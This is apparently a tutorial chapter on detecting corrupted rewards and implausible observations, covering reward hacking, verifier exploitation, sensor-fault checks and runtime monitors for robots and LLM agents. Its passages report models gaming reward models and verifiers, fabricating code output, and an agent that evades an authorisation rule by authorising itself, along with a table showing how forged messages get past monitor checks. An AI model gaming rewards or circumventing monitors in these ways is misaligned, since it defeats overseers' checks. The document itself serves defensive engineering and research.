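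A threshold set too low admits mediocre states, and one set too high leaves too few sound states to dilute the corrupt one, as these figures for the same 100 states show.

| Threshold | Shortest list | Chance of a sound state | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 95% | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 80% | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

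The fourth assumption requires half of all states to be worth at least 0.5, but the cart can park well in only a few positions. The guarantee also holds only on average over the random choice, and an agent that picks the corrupt state stays there and earns nothing.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and up to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goals, ordinary Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was 0.009. The quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned a true reward of 0.77 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32 over 100 runs. With a single goal it earned only 0.05, well below the 0.45 it would get by choosing evenly between the goal tile and the corrupt tile.

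### Spiky corruption

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, try to find the corrupt states instead of diluting their effect. They assume that the true reward is smooth, so that the true rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between them, as defined by the designer. They also assume that corrupt readings are "spiky", meaning they break this limit more severely than sound readings do.

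The algorithm compares each state with every other state and totals the amounts by which their differences in reward exceed the limit. It flags states in order, starting with the largest total, until the remaining readings are consistent with one another. Suppose five cells in a row, each a distance of 1 from the next, have readings of 5, 6, 11, 6 and 5. The middle reading differs from each of the others by 4 more than the limit, so the middle cell's total is 16, while every other cell's total is 4. The algorithm flags the middle cell and stops, because the other four readings are consistent. It then replaces the flagged reading with the lowest value that the unflagged readings allow, here 6 − 1 = 5, so that an overestimated reward cannot draw the agent to a flagged state.

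Mancuso and colleagues tried this in two simple gridworlds. The algorithm identified the corrupt cells, and the agent learned the optimal policy.

The method can fail badly when the fault covers several adjacent cells. If the five cells read 5, 11, 11, 11 and 5, and the three in the middle are corrupt, each outer cell has a total of 12 and each middle cell only 8, so the algorithm flags the two correct readings and keeps the three false ones. A reward that is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else causes a different problem. The goal is itself a spike, so a distance scale strict enough to catch a false 1 would flag the goal too.

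### Caps on reward readings

A simpler hand-written check is a cap, which lowers any reward reading above a fixed maximum to that maximum. It doesn't require a measure of distance between states, and it can run on one reading at a time. But it only limits the size of an error, and a reading can be corrupt without being unusually large. The robot in the shower gets a reading of 1, which is a legitimate reward value, so a cap at 1 leaves the reading unchanged.

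A cap can also be too weak when the false reading is unusually large. Suppose the goal in a gridworld is worth 10, and a corrupt cell is worth 6 but reads 11. A cap at 10 lowers the false reading to 10, the same as the goal's reward, so an agent that starts closer to the corrupt cell would still go there. Discarding readings above 10 would work better than lowering them, if the designer knows that no genuine reward exceeds 10.

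Caps help when the highest readings are the least reliable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on scores from a second model that predicts human preferences. Without a cap, the scores kept rising while the answers got worse. A fixed ceiling on the score reduced the problem. Clipping each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean did not, and a judge model preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 0% of the time. This is probably because the language model's own scores determine the running mean, so the cap rises as the language model learns to inflate them. The best method compared each score with that of a reference answer and flattened large differences, and the judge preferred its answers 71% of the time.

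### Reward models and verifiers

Many recent systems take their reward from a neural network that watches the robot. These networks make errors that training exploits. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on a task in which a robot was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel. The model gave a score of 5 out of 5 while the gripper still held the toy in the air. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated robot on such judgements in a nut-assembly task. The robot collected high rewards without ever completing the task.

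One hand-written remedy is a confidence threshold. *VLAW* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the reward model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. However, a threshold cannot remove false positives that score as highly as real successes.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found errors of this sort when they trained a robot to open the middle drawer. The reward model gave an average score of 0.64 to successful runs, 0.61 to runs that opened the wrong drawer, and 0.32 across all runs. Training on the reward model raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training on the reward model.

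The success rate alone would have shown steady improvement. Luo and colleagues therefore propose running the initial policy before training, labeling the outcomes, and checking whether a harmful outcome scores above the average of the outcomes it could replace. This check correctly predicted the direction in all nine of their studies.

They also tried a hand-written rule that set the reward to zero whenever an object not named in the instruction moved. The rule failed because successful runs also nudged the other drawers. They solved the problem by putting those objects back in their starting positions in the simulator, rendering the images again and scoring the new ones. This removed the credit for opening the wrong drawer without penalising an accidental nudge.

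Language models trained on mathematics or code often get their reward from a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects each answer. Random verifier errors are fairly harmless. If a verifier accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 30% of good ones, the average reward is still 0.7 for good answers and 0.3 for bad ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model trained at those error rates reached a peak test reward of 0.869, compared with 0.892 when both rates were 5%.

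Errors tied to a particular behaviour are more dangerous because the model can learn that behaviour. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the code's output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Using a perfect verifier at every tenth training step largely repaired the first case, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step.

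The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, limiting that range to one side made the final result worse, even though the verifier made fewer errors at the start. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that the damage depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

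Some persistent errors are hard to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on a widely used set of programming tasks whose tests accept certain wrong programs every time. These false acceptances inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but after 400 steps the main model did only 0.2 points worse on new tasks than one trained with much more thorough tests. The share of falsely rewarded programs did not grow. In the largest category of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, with no sign that the model had learned to exploit the tests.

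Zhang could also predict which tasks would give false rewards by sampling 16 solutions per task from the untrained model. Like Luo and colleagues' check, this one covers only behaviour that the initial policy produces, so it can miss an error that the agent first reaches after improving.

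## Writing checks for implausible observations

A cap on the reward tests one number against a fixed limit. Sensor readings and object labels allow more informative tests, because they should be consistent with earlier readings, the agent's movements and the other sensors. The simplest checks need only a single reading, and the better ones need stored earlier readings, a model of the machine or a second sensor. In the formulas below, zₜ is the cart's distance reading at step t, and each formula is a condition that a plausible reading satisfies.

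### Format, range and freshness

A format check tests whether a message contains what the program expects, such as one number in metres. A range check adds the limits of the sensor. If the cart's sensor can measure up to 50 m, the rule is

0 ≤ zₜ ≤ 50

A range check catches error codes such as −1 or 65,535 that some sensors send in place of a reading. It can miss NaN ("not a number"), a special value that many programs use to represent a failed calculation, because ordering comparisons with NaN are always false. Code that rejects a reading if it is below 0 or above 50 therefore accepts NaN, while code that accepts a reading only if it is at least 0 and at most 50 rejects it.

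The range check passes a +4 m bias at any true distance up to 46 m, so the cart can hit the obstacle at 4.5 m/s without any reading going out of range. It also passes a zero that software substitutes for a missing reading.

A freshness check compares the time now with the time of the measurement:

now − time of measurement ≤ 0.15 s

The sensor reports every 0.1 s, so this limit allows for a little jitter but not for a lost message. It also catches a constant delay of half a second, which makes the reading 5 m too long at full speed and leads to a collision at about 5.5 m/s. The rule needs the time of measurement, because a reading that spent half a second in a queue looks new if the receiving program stamps it on arrival. A frozen sensor also passes if it keeps attaching new times to its old value.

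### Rate of change and the last action

At full speed, the cart's reading should fall by 1 m per step. With some tolerance for noise, the rule is

0.7 ≤ zₜ₋₁ − zₜ ≤ 1.3

Because the rule has a lower limit, it catches a frozen sensor, which the one-sided rule in the first section missed. It also catches a +4 m bias when the bias first appears. If the cart moves from 20 m to 19 m as the fault begins, the reading rises from 20 m to 23 m, and the rule raises an alarm. The next reading is 22 m, a fall of 1 m, so the rule passes it and every later reading. If the bias was there when the cart started up, the rule never raises an alarm.

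One remedy is to take the last accepted reading, subtract 1 m for every step since, and compare each new reading with the result. The alarm then lasts as long as the bias does. But if the first accepted reading was false, the rule rejects all the correct readings that follow.

Neither version of the rule catches a slow drift. Suppose the error starts at zero when the cart is 40 m away and grows by 0.1 m per step. The reading falls by 0.9 m per step, well within the tolerance. It first drops below 12 m when the cart is 8 m from the obstacle, so the cart hits at 4.5 m/s, just as it did with the 4 m bias. With a drift of 0.29 m per step, the cart reaches the obstacle at full speed, and the rule raises no alarm.

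The rule also raises false alarms when the cart brakes. As the cart slows, its reading falls by less at each step, and on the seventh reading after braking begins the fall is only 0.675 m. A better rule predicts the new reading from the last action:

|zₜ − (zₜ₋₁ − vΔt + ½aΔt²)| ≤ 0.3

Here v is the speed at the previous step, Δt is 0.1 s, and a is the deceleration that the last action should have caused, 5 m/s² for braking and 0 for holding speed. The residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a similar rule for a vehicle that estimates its own motion from successive laser scans. The estimated movement must be physically possible for the vehicle.

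The same drift passes this rule, because its residual is only 0.1 m at each step. Comparing readings ten steps apart with a tolerance of 0.5 m catches it, because at full speed the reading should fall by 10 m, and with the drift it falls by only 9 m. The wider gap doesn't increase the noise in the two readings, but an error in the speed adds up. A speed that is 2% wrong contributes 0.2 m over ten steps, which limits how far apart the readings can usefully be.

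The same effect occurs on the oily floor. If the cart calculates its speed from its braking commands, the one-step residual stays below 0.2 m until the collision. But the difference between the reading and the position predicted from the start of braking exceeds 0.3 m after 0.8 s, which raises an alarm even though the reading is correct.

### Agreement between sensors

With a second distance sensor beside the first, the rule is simply

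|zₜ⁽¹⁾ − zₜ⁽²⁾| ≤ 0.5

A check that compares two sensors catches a bias in one of them at every step, even if the bias was there from the start, and it catches a drift of 0.1 m per step on the sixth step. It misses any error that both sensors share, and two sensors of the same model may well share a calibration error.

Sensors on a car report lists of obstacles, so a program has to match the lists first. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone keep only the obstacles in the region that both sensors can see, pair them so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, and run three tests:

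- **Count:** both lists have the same number of obstacles.
- **Position:** the two members of every pair are less than 2.5 m apart.
- **Class:** the two members of every pair have the same label.

The count test passes if one sensor misses a real obstacle and also reports one that doesn't exist. The position test usually catches this, because the program pairs the false obstacle with the real one.

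In one simulation, a car approached a deer that its camera failed to detect. The radar did detect it, so the count test failed 7.19 s before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and could brake at 6 m/s², so it needed only 1.4 s to stop. The deer then moved out of the radar's field of view and into the lidar's. Neither the lidar nor the camera detected it, so their lists matched and the test passed for a few metres, until the deer re-entered the radar's view. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came on average 7.54 s before the collision, with no false alarms.

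### Labels over time and domain rules

An object label has no rate of change, but it should not switch back and forth. Kang and colleagues let a programmer write this kind of rule by supplying a function that identifies each object, a list of attributes that should stay the same, and a time T. The check for objects that vanish and return is then

```
for each tracked object:
    if it appears, disappears and reappears within T seconds:
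        flag it
```

An object may enter or leave the picture only once within T seconds, so it may not leave and return in that time. Likewise, a label may not change from A to B and back to A within T seconds. For a program that reads heart traces, Kang and colleagues set T to 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least that much signal before diagnosing atrial fibrillation.

The check doesn't catch a label that is wrong in every frame. It also doesn't catch an object that the detector never finds, since there is nothing to track. If the tracker gives one car two identities, the check reports an error even though the detector was right both times.

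Domain rules use knowledge of a particular place or task. One of Kang and colleagues' rules for traffic video flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily, since three real vehicles are rarely in nearly the same place. A rule for the cart could require a reading of 20 ± 0.5 m when it is parked at a mark 20 m from the obstacle before each run. This takes almost no effort and catches a bias that the rate rule misses, but only if the bias is present when the cart is parked. Kang and colleagues also list checks that alter the input deliberately, for example by adding slight noise to an image and testing whether the label changes, which requires running the perception software a second time.

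The table applies five of these checks to the cart, with the rate rule in its simple form and the cart at full speed.

| Fault | Range | Freshness | Rate | 20 m mark | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 m from start-up | passes | passes | passes | caught | caught |
| +4 m appearing mid-run | passes | passes | one alarm | passes | caught |
| Drift of 0.1 m per step, mid-run | passes | passes | passes | passes | caught on step 6 |
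| Frozen at 30 m mid-run, new timestamps | passes | passes | caught | passes | caught |
| Constant half-second delay, true timestamps | passes | caught | passes | passes | caught |
| +4 m in both sensors from start-up | passes | passes | passes | caught | passes |

The second sensor is the most informative check and the most expensive. The last row of the table is a reason to keep the mark on the floor even with a second sensor.

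### How well model assertions work

Kang and colleagues tested six such checks on real data. Three ran on night-time video of a street, where a detector trained on still images looked for vehicles. The flicker check flagged vehicles that vanished and returned, the appear check flagged vehicles that showed up only briefly, and the multibox check flagged three heavily overlapping boxes. The agree check compared camera and lidar detections in driving data, and the other two checks covered heart traces and faces in television news.

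For each check, the researchers drew 50 alarms at random and determined whether the model's output was wrong. The line counts include helper functions, such as the code that computes how much two boxes overlap.

| Check | Lines of code | Alarms where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | 60 | 96% |
| Appear | 35 | 88% |
| Multibox | 28 | 100% |
| Agree | 28 | 98% |
| TV news | 39 | 100% |
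| Heart trace | 50 | 100% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. At the lowest precision, 88%, six of the 50 alarms were caused by errors in the code that decides which boxes belong to the same vehicle, not by the detector. Fifty alarms is a small sample. If 6% of a check's alarms were false, there would still be about a 5% chance that a sample of 50 would contain no false ones.

The model was highly confident in some of its errors. The ten most confident errors that each video check found included boxes with higher confidence than 94% of all the boxes in the video. When a vehicle's box flickered out, there was no box to score, so the researchers used the average confidence of the boxes in the surrounding frames.

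Precision doesn't measure how many errors a check misses. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 errors in an hour of video, and a check correctly flags 50 of them and raises no false alarms. Its precision is 100%, but it has missed 950 errors. Recall is the share of errors that a check finds. To measure it, someone has to find the missed errors another way, for example by labelling a sample of the frames that raised no alarm.

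In Kang and colleagues' printed example, the agree check looks only for lidar boxes without a matching camera box, so it raises no alarm when the camera detects a car that the lidar misses. A second loop that checks for the reverse would fix this. The flicker check depends on the sampling rate, and the researchers considered the driving data's two images per second too few for it.

The alarms also helped repair the detector. When a vehicle disappears for one frame, its position in the frames before and after suggests where the missing box should be. Kang and colleagues used such corrections to retrain the street-video detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker check. Its score on a standard 0-to-100 measure of detection accuracy rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels. They did not thoroughly test the checks in systems that must react in real time.

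### Working out which module is wrong

A failed comparison shows that something is wrong but not where. Identifying the failed part matters when a machine has to keep running on the others. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) address this problem in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, using a theory developed for computers whose processors test one another. In this theory, a test run by a working module always gives the correct result, while a test run by a faulty module may give any result.

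They use the example of a ring of five modules, where each tests the next and module 5 tests module 1. Suppose module 5 finds a fault in module 1 and all the other tests pass. If at most one module is faulty, it must be module 1. If two can be faulty, module 2 might be faulty as well, because only module 1 tests it, and a faulty module's test results can't be trusted. The results fit both cases, so no program can use them to tell whether module 2 is faulty.

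In general, a system of n modules can identify every set of up to t faulty modules exactly when three conditions hold:

1. n is at least 2t + 1.
2. At least t other modules test each module.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

The first condition means that most of the modules must be working correctly. Two distance sensors on the cart are enough to detect a fault but not to tell which sensor has it. Locating one faulty sensor takes three sensors, and locating two takes five. The ring has enough modules for t = 2 but fails the second condition because each module is tested by only one other. Adding tests between existing modules can therefore help in cases where adding hardware would not.

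The 2022 work by Antonante and colleagues applies the theory to Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Its lidar, camera and radar programs each produce a list of obstacles, and a fusion program combines them. The count, position and class tests on all six pairs of lists make 18 tests. How many simultaneous faults these tests can identify depends on how reliable they are:

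| What the tests do when something is wrong | Faults identifiable for certain |
|---|---|
| Always fail | 5 |
| May pass if everything they compare is faulty | 3 |
| May pass or fail | 0 |

The tests in the last row are the easiest to write. Two classifiers trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and comparing their outputs won't catch it.

Even without a guarantee of being right, a program can make a good guess about what is faulty. The simplest method is to assume that everything involved in a failed test is faulty. Another is to assume that the least reliable sensor is at fault. A third is to look for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the failures. The most elaborate method is to use a factor graph to look for the most probable explanation, after estimating from examples how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues compared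 these methods on simulated drives, where the simulator supplies the true positions of all obstacles.

| Method | Correct on which parts were faulty | Correct on whether anything was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blame everything in a failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% |
| Blame the least reliable sensor | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The factor graph was the best at locating faults, but it beat a fixed ranking of the sensors by less than a point, on a test set of only 165 moments. It was the worst at detecting that anything was wrong, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. The rule "alarm if any test fails" did better at this, so it suits an engineer who only wants to know whether to trust the current observation. The factor graph's 93.3% score also overstates how well it found faults, since most parts are sound most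 of the time. Its precision was 85%, but it missed a third of the faults (67% recall).

### Temporal logic

Code that checks a condition over time has to store earlier frames, track each object and count how long the condition has held, and programmers make mistakes in this kind of code. Temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on sequences, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The engineer writes the check as a formula, and a general-purpose monitor does the bookkeeping.

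Antonante and colleagues give an example of such a rule for a driving system, which could be written as

always, for every object x: if x is a cyclist with probability above 0.7, then x is a cyclist with probability above 0.6 in each of the next 5 frames

The second limit is lower than the first so that a small dip, say from 0.71 to 0.65, raises no alarm. If the label changes, the monitor can raise an alarm in that frame, but it has to wait five frames to confirm that the rule held. The monitor raises no alarm for a cyclist whom the software never recognises with a probability above 0.7, because the "if" part of the rule is never true.

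*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that evaluates rules like this while the perception software is running, and connects it to a driving simulator and a widely used robotics platform. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a richer language that can also express objects' relative positions, with a monitor for recorded data. This approach assumes that a tracker gives each object a unique identity in all frames. The appear check's false alarms come from the same assumption, which a formal language doesn't remove.

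All these rules refer to objects, so they need software that has already found the objects. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write rules about images directly. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and similar scenes usually get similar lists. The engineer supplies one or more reference images of a condition, such as a gripper not holding anything. The condition counts as true when

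smallest distance from the current embedding to a reference embedding ≤ ε

In the paper's example, the rule is that the gripper must always be empty, and a frame satisfies it if the distance to the nearest reference image is within ε, set to 0.409. Over four frames, the distance is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three frames satisfy the rule, and the fourth, in which the robot has picked up the object, breaks it by about 0.02. The monitor reports the smallest margin over the whole sequence, so an engineer can see the distance approaching the limit before it crosses it.

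Kapoor and colleagues scored such rules against the truth using F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect monitor. In a simple navigation task, the rules scored between 0.80 and 0.85. On three simulated robot-arm tasks they averaged 0.817, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two methods that score how unusual an image is. On recordings of real robots they scored 0.813 and got the order of the steps right in four of five episodes. A vision-language model asked to judge the same steps scored 0.390, but it was a small model from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about current models.

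The failed episode had steps that looked alike, and their embeddings overlapped, so no threshold could separate the two conditions. An embedding distance of 0.427 is also hard to interpret, while it is easy to see what is wrong when a car vanishes for one frame.

Another weakness of the method as a defence against corrupted observations is that it was built to monitor what the robot does and does not check the camera image itself. If the camera freezes on a picture of an empty gripper, the distance stays small and the rule "always empty" passes for as long as the fault lasts. The method would need a separate freshness or rate check on the images before it uses them.

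### Agents that read text and tool results

Many agents built on language models observe the world through text. They call tools, such as a program that looks up an order or a calendar, and use the results to choose their next action. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes checking these agents by applying rules to the record of everything they have received and done. Several of the cart's checks also apply to these agents.

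A format check tests whether a tool call has the right fields, and a range check might require a refund to be positive and no larger than the order total. A freshness check tests whether information is recent enough to act on. For example, a calendar agent that looked up someone's availability early in a conversation should look again before booking a meeting much later. A source check verifies where each fact came from. An order number in a refund request should appear in an earlier result from the order system, because otherwise the model may have made it up.

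Rate-of-change checks don't carry over so easily, because no physical limit stops an account balance from going from 10 to 10,000 between two messages. Checks on the order of events can partly replace them by relating each step to earlier ones. Barke and Murali describe an agent that tries to refund an order. The call has all the right fields, but according to the order system, the customer has not yet shipped the item back. The monitor requires a status of "received" before any refund, so it blocks the call, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return.

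A rule about the order of events covers only the events it mentions. Barke and Murali give the example of requiring an agent to read an email before replying to it. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies has obeyed the rule. They suggest listing the permitted actions and blocking all others, which would catch the leak but requires someone to think of every legitimate action in advance.

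*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) compared checks on single calls with checks on whole sequences. The simulated agent organised medical evacuations and handled patients' records. The researchers wrote nine sequences that broke a rule only through a combination of steps, and nine legitimate ones. Checking each call separately missed six of the nine violations and blocked three of the legitimate sequences. Combining rules on location, order and text content stopped all nine violations, blocked no legitimate sequences and took a few microseconds per event. However, the researchers had designed the violations around their own rules, and the text check was a fixed list of words that a paraphrase would get past.

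Their rules also contained a programming error, in which two parts of the code looked up the same permission under different names. The hand-written violation that tested this code included no permission, so both lookups failed and the mismatch stayed hidden. When the researchers generated random variations, the monitor refused all 33 legitimate requests of one kind. Hand-written checks need tests on cases that should pass as well as on cases that should fail.

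The more serious difference from the cart is that text is easy to forge. Someone who writes a false message can make it satisfy the rules, whereas a distance sensor's drift doesn't depend on the rule meant to catch it.

| Check | What it requires | How a false message can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Format | the expected fields and values | copy a genuine message |
| Freshness | a recent time | state a recent time |
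| Source | a trusted sender | name a trusted sender in the text |
| Order | an approval before the action | supply the approval |

Kekatos and colleagues found the last of these in their own system. One rule required an authorisation before the agent released a patient's record. The agent had access to the tool that issued authorisations, so it could satisfy the rule by authorising itself. They changed the monitor to record who had issued each authorisation and to ignore any from the agent. In this test, a separate rule on where records could go still blocked the forbidden transfer. They also found three tools that could put a record in a forbidden place without going through the location check.

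For the middle rows, the program that delivers a message should similarly record its sender and time of arrival, and the checks should use that record and ignore any sender or time given in the message itself. This stops a customer's email from passing as a result from the order system. It doesn't help if the order system is wrong. If a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, the status "received" arrives in the right format, on time and from the right source, and the agent pays the refund.

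## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

Most of the checks in the previous section contain a number that somebody has to choose, such as the 0.3 m tolerance on the cart's residual. A tighter tolerance misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms. Waiting for more readings before raising the alarm can reduce both kinds of error, but at full speed the cart moves 1 m closer to the obstacle with each reading.

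### Choosing a tolerance

Suppose the residuals of a working sensor follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.091 m. A tolerance of 0.3 m then raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps. The cart takes ten steps a second, or 36,000 an hour, which means 36 false alarms an hour. The table shows false alarms at other tolerances and the chance of catching a 0.4 m bias at the step where it appears.

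| Tolerance | False alarms per hour | Chance of catching the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | about 1,000 | 99% |
| 0.3 m | 36 | 86% |
| 0.4 m | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 m | 0.0015 | 14% |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic about false alarms, because real sensors tend to produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. A safer method is to set the tolerance from a recording of the machine in normal operation. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the engineer sorts the residuals by size and picks the value that 99.9% of them stay below. The cart can record 10,000 steps in 17 minutes, but only ten of those residuals will lie above the chosen value, so the estimate is rough. If the recording contains an unnoticed fault, the tolerance may be too wide for the check to catch it.

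Another option is to limit the chance of a false alarm per run. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this for a surgical robot in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, using a neural network that scores how far each camera image departs from what normally follows the robot's last few images and commands. They took the highest score from each of N successful runs, sorted these peaks from lowest to highest, and set the threshold to the peak in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This method, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees that the probability of any alarm in a new normal run is at most α, provided the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. With 39 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the second-highest peak. With 19 runs it is the highest, and the method can't guarantee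 a false-alarm probability below 5%.

A cart that starts 40 m from the obstacle finishes its run in about 5 seconds, so it makes 720 runs an hour if it drives continuously. At a 5% chance of a false alarm per run, that is again 36 false alarms an hour.

With the robot's wrist camera, Huang and colleagues detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of normal runs. When they trained the network four times from different random starting points, detection averaged 93.4% and false alarms averaged 4.7%, so the headline result was somewhat lucky. On average, the alarm came 0.98 s after the failure began, and in that time the cart would travel nearly all of the 10 m it needs to stop.

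*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes thresholds based on peak scores as simple but conservative. The noisiest moment of a run determines the threshold for all the quieter ones. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) instead lets the threshold vary during the run, which suits a robot that repeats the same movements on a schedule. But the cart may start from 20 m or 40 m, so a tolerance that depends on its speed would make more sense.

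If the threshold is very high, even a good detector can raise alarms too late, or not at all. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. The one that best separated abnormal scores from normal ones used the highest score in held-out normal data as its threshold. Its average delay was 272 steps out of a possible 334, where 334 meant no alarm. A threshold can also be too low. As *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out, a detector that raises an alarm immediately on every run has a very short detection time, so delays mean little without the false alarm rate.

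### How many alarms are real

Suppose the cart's sensor develops a real fault once in 1,000 hours. At 36 false alarms an hour, the check raises 36,000 false alarms in that time, so only about one alarm in 36,000 is real, even if the check never misses a fault. If each alarm stops the cart, false alarms stop it every 100 seconds on average. For half the alarms to be real, the check could raise only one false alarm per 1,000 hours, or one in 36 million steps.

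Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. If the software flags all 20 and one in 100,000 of the harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags only 70% of the intrusive records, that share falls to 58%. But if it flags one in 1,000 of the harmless records, the share drops to about 2%, even if it flags all 20 intrusive ones. Axelsson expected the person in charge to soon start ignoring every alarm. The same arithmetic applies to any rare fault.

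False alarms from separate checks add up. Five checks with a false alarm rate of 0.1% each can together raise up to 180 false alarms an hour. Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies to each of the robot's two cameras separately, so the chance that at least one camera raises a false alarm can be up to twice as high as for a single camera.

### Three violations in a row

An easy way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after three consecutive residuals exceed the tolerance. If violations are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the cart would have a false alarm about once every 28,000 hours.

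Violations are often not independent, because sunlight or a dirty lens can affect many readings in a row. Suppose each violation has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The chance that any given step completes a run of three is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025%. That is nine steps an hour, 250,000 times as many as if violations were independent.

The cart's residuals would be related even if its reading errors were independent, because the check uses each reading twice, first as the new reading and then as the starting point for the next prediction. A single reading that is 5 m too long therefore causes two violations, one in each direction.

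Waiting for the third violation also delays the alarm by 0.2 s. The cart travels 2 m in that time, its entire safety margin. The rule would also miss a +4 m bias that appears mid-run, because that changes only one residual.

### From the sequential probability ratio test to CUSUM

Counting violations records only whether each residual exceeds the threshold, so a residual of 0.29 m counts as normal even if the previous twenty were also 0.29 m. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses the size of every residual. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method. After each reading, the test calculates how likely the data so far would be with a fault, divided by how likely they would be without one. The test reports a fault if this ratio rises above an upper boundary, reports no fault if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise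 takes another reading.

The acceptable error rates determine the boundaries. For a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a missed fault, Wald's approximation puts them at 0.99/0.001 = 990 and 0.01/0.999, or about 0.01. For given error rates, the test needs the fewest possible readings on average. But it ends once the readings indicate that the sensor is working, so it can't detect a later failure.

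The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by starting again whenever the evidence points to normal operation. For readings that are too long, the rule is

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

Here rₜ is the residual, the reading minus the prediction, and k is a constant called the slack. The sum g starts at zero, and the check raises an alarm when g reaches a threshold h. In normal operation the residuals average zero, so subtracting the slack tends to lower g. The maximum keeps g from going below zero. Without it, a long period without faults would build up a large negative total and delay the next real alarm. A second sum with the sign of the residual reversed catches readings that are too short.

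The slack should be half the shift that the engineer most wants to catch (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). This follows from Wald's test, where the log-likelihood ratio for normally distributed residuals changes at each step in proportion to the residual minus half the shift.

### The cart with drift

The one-step rule misses a drift of 0.1 m per step because its tolerance is 0.3 m. For CUSUM, the slack is half the drift per step, or 0.05 m, and the threshold is 1 m. If the drift begins when the cart is 48 m from the obstacle and there is no other noise, each residual is 0.1 m, so the CUSUM sum g grows by 0.05 m per step.

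| Steps since the drift began | True distance | Reading | Bias | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 m | 47.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.05 m |
| 10 | 38 m | 39 m | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| 20 | 28 m | 30 m | 2 m | 1 m (alarm) |
| 40 | 8 m | 12 m | 4 m | 2 m |

The alarm comes after 20 steps, when the bias is 2 m and the cart has 28 m left to stop. Without the check, the policy would brake at step 40, when the true distance is 8 m, and the cart would hit the obstacle at 4.5 m/s.

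The 1 m threshold suits this cart because its safety margin allows for a bias of up to 2 m. If the same drift begins less than 30 m from the obstacle, the cart brakes before the alarm, but it stops in time because the bias is still below 2 m.

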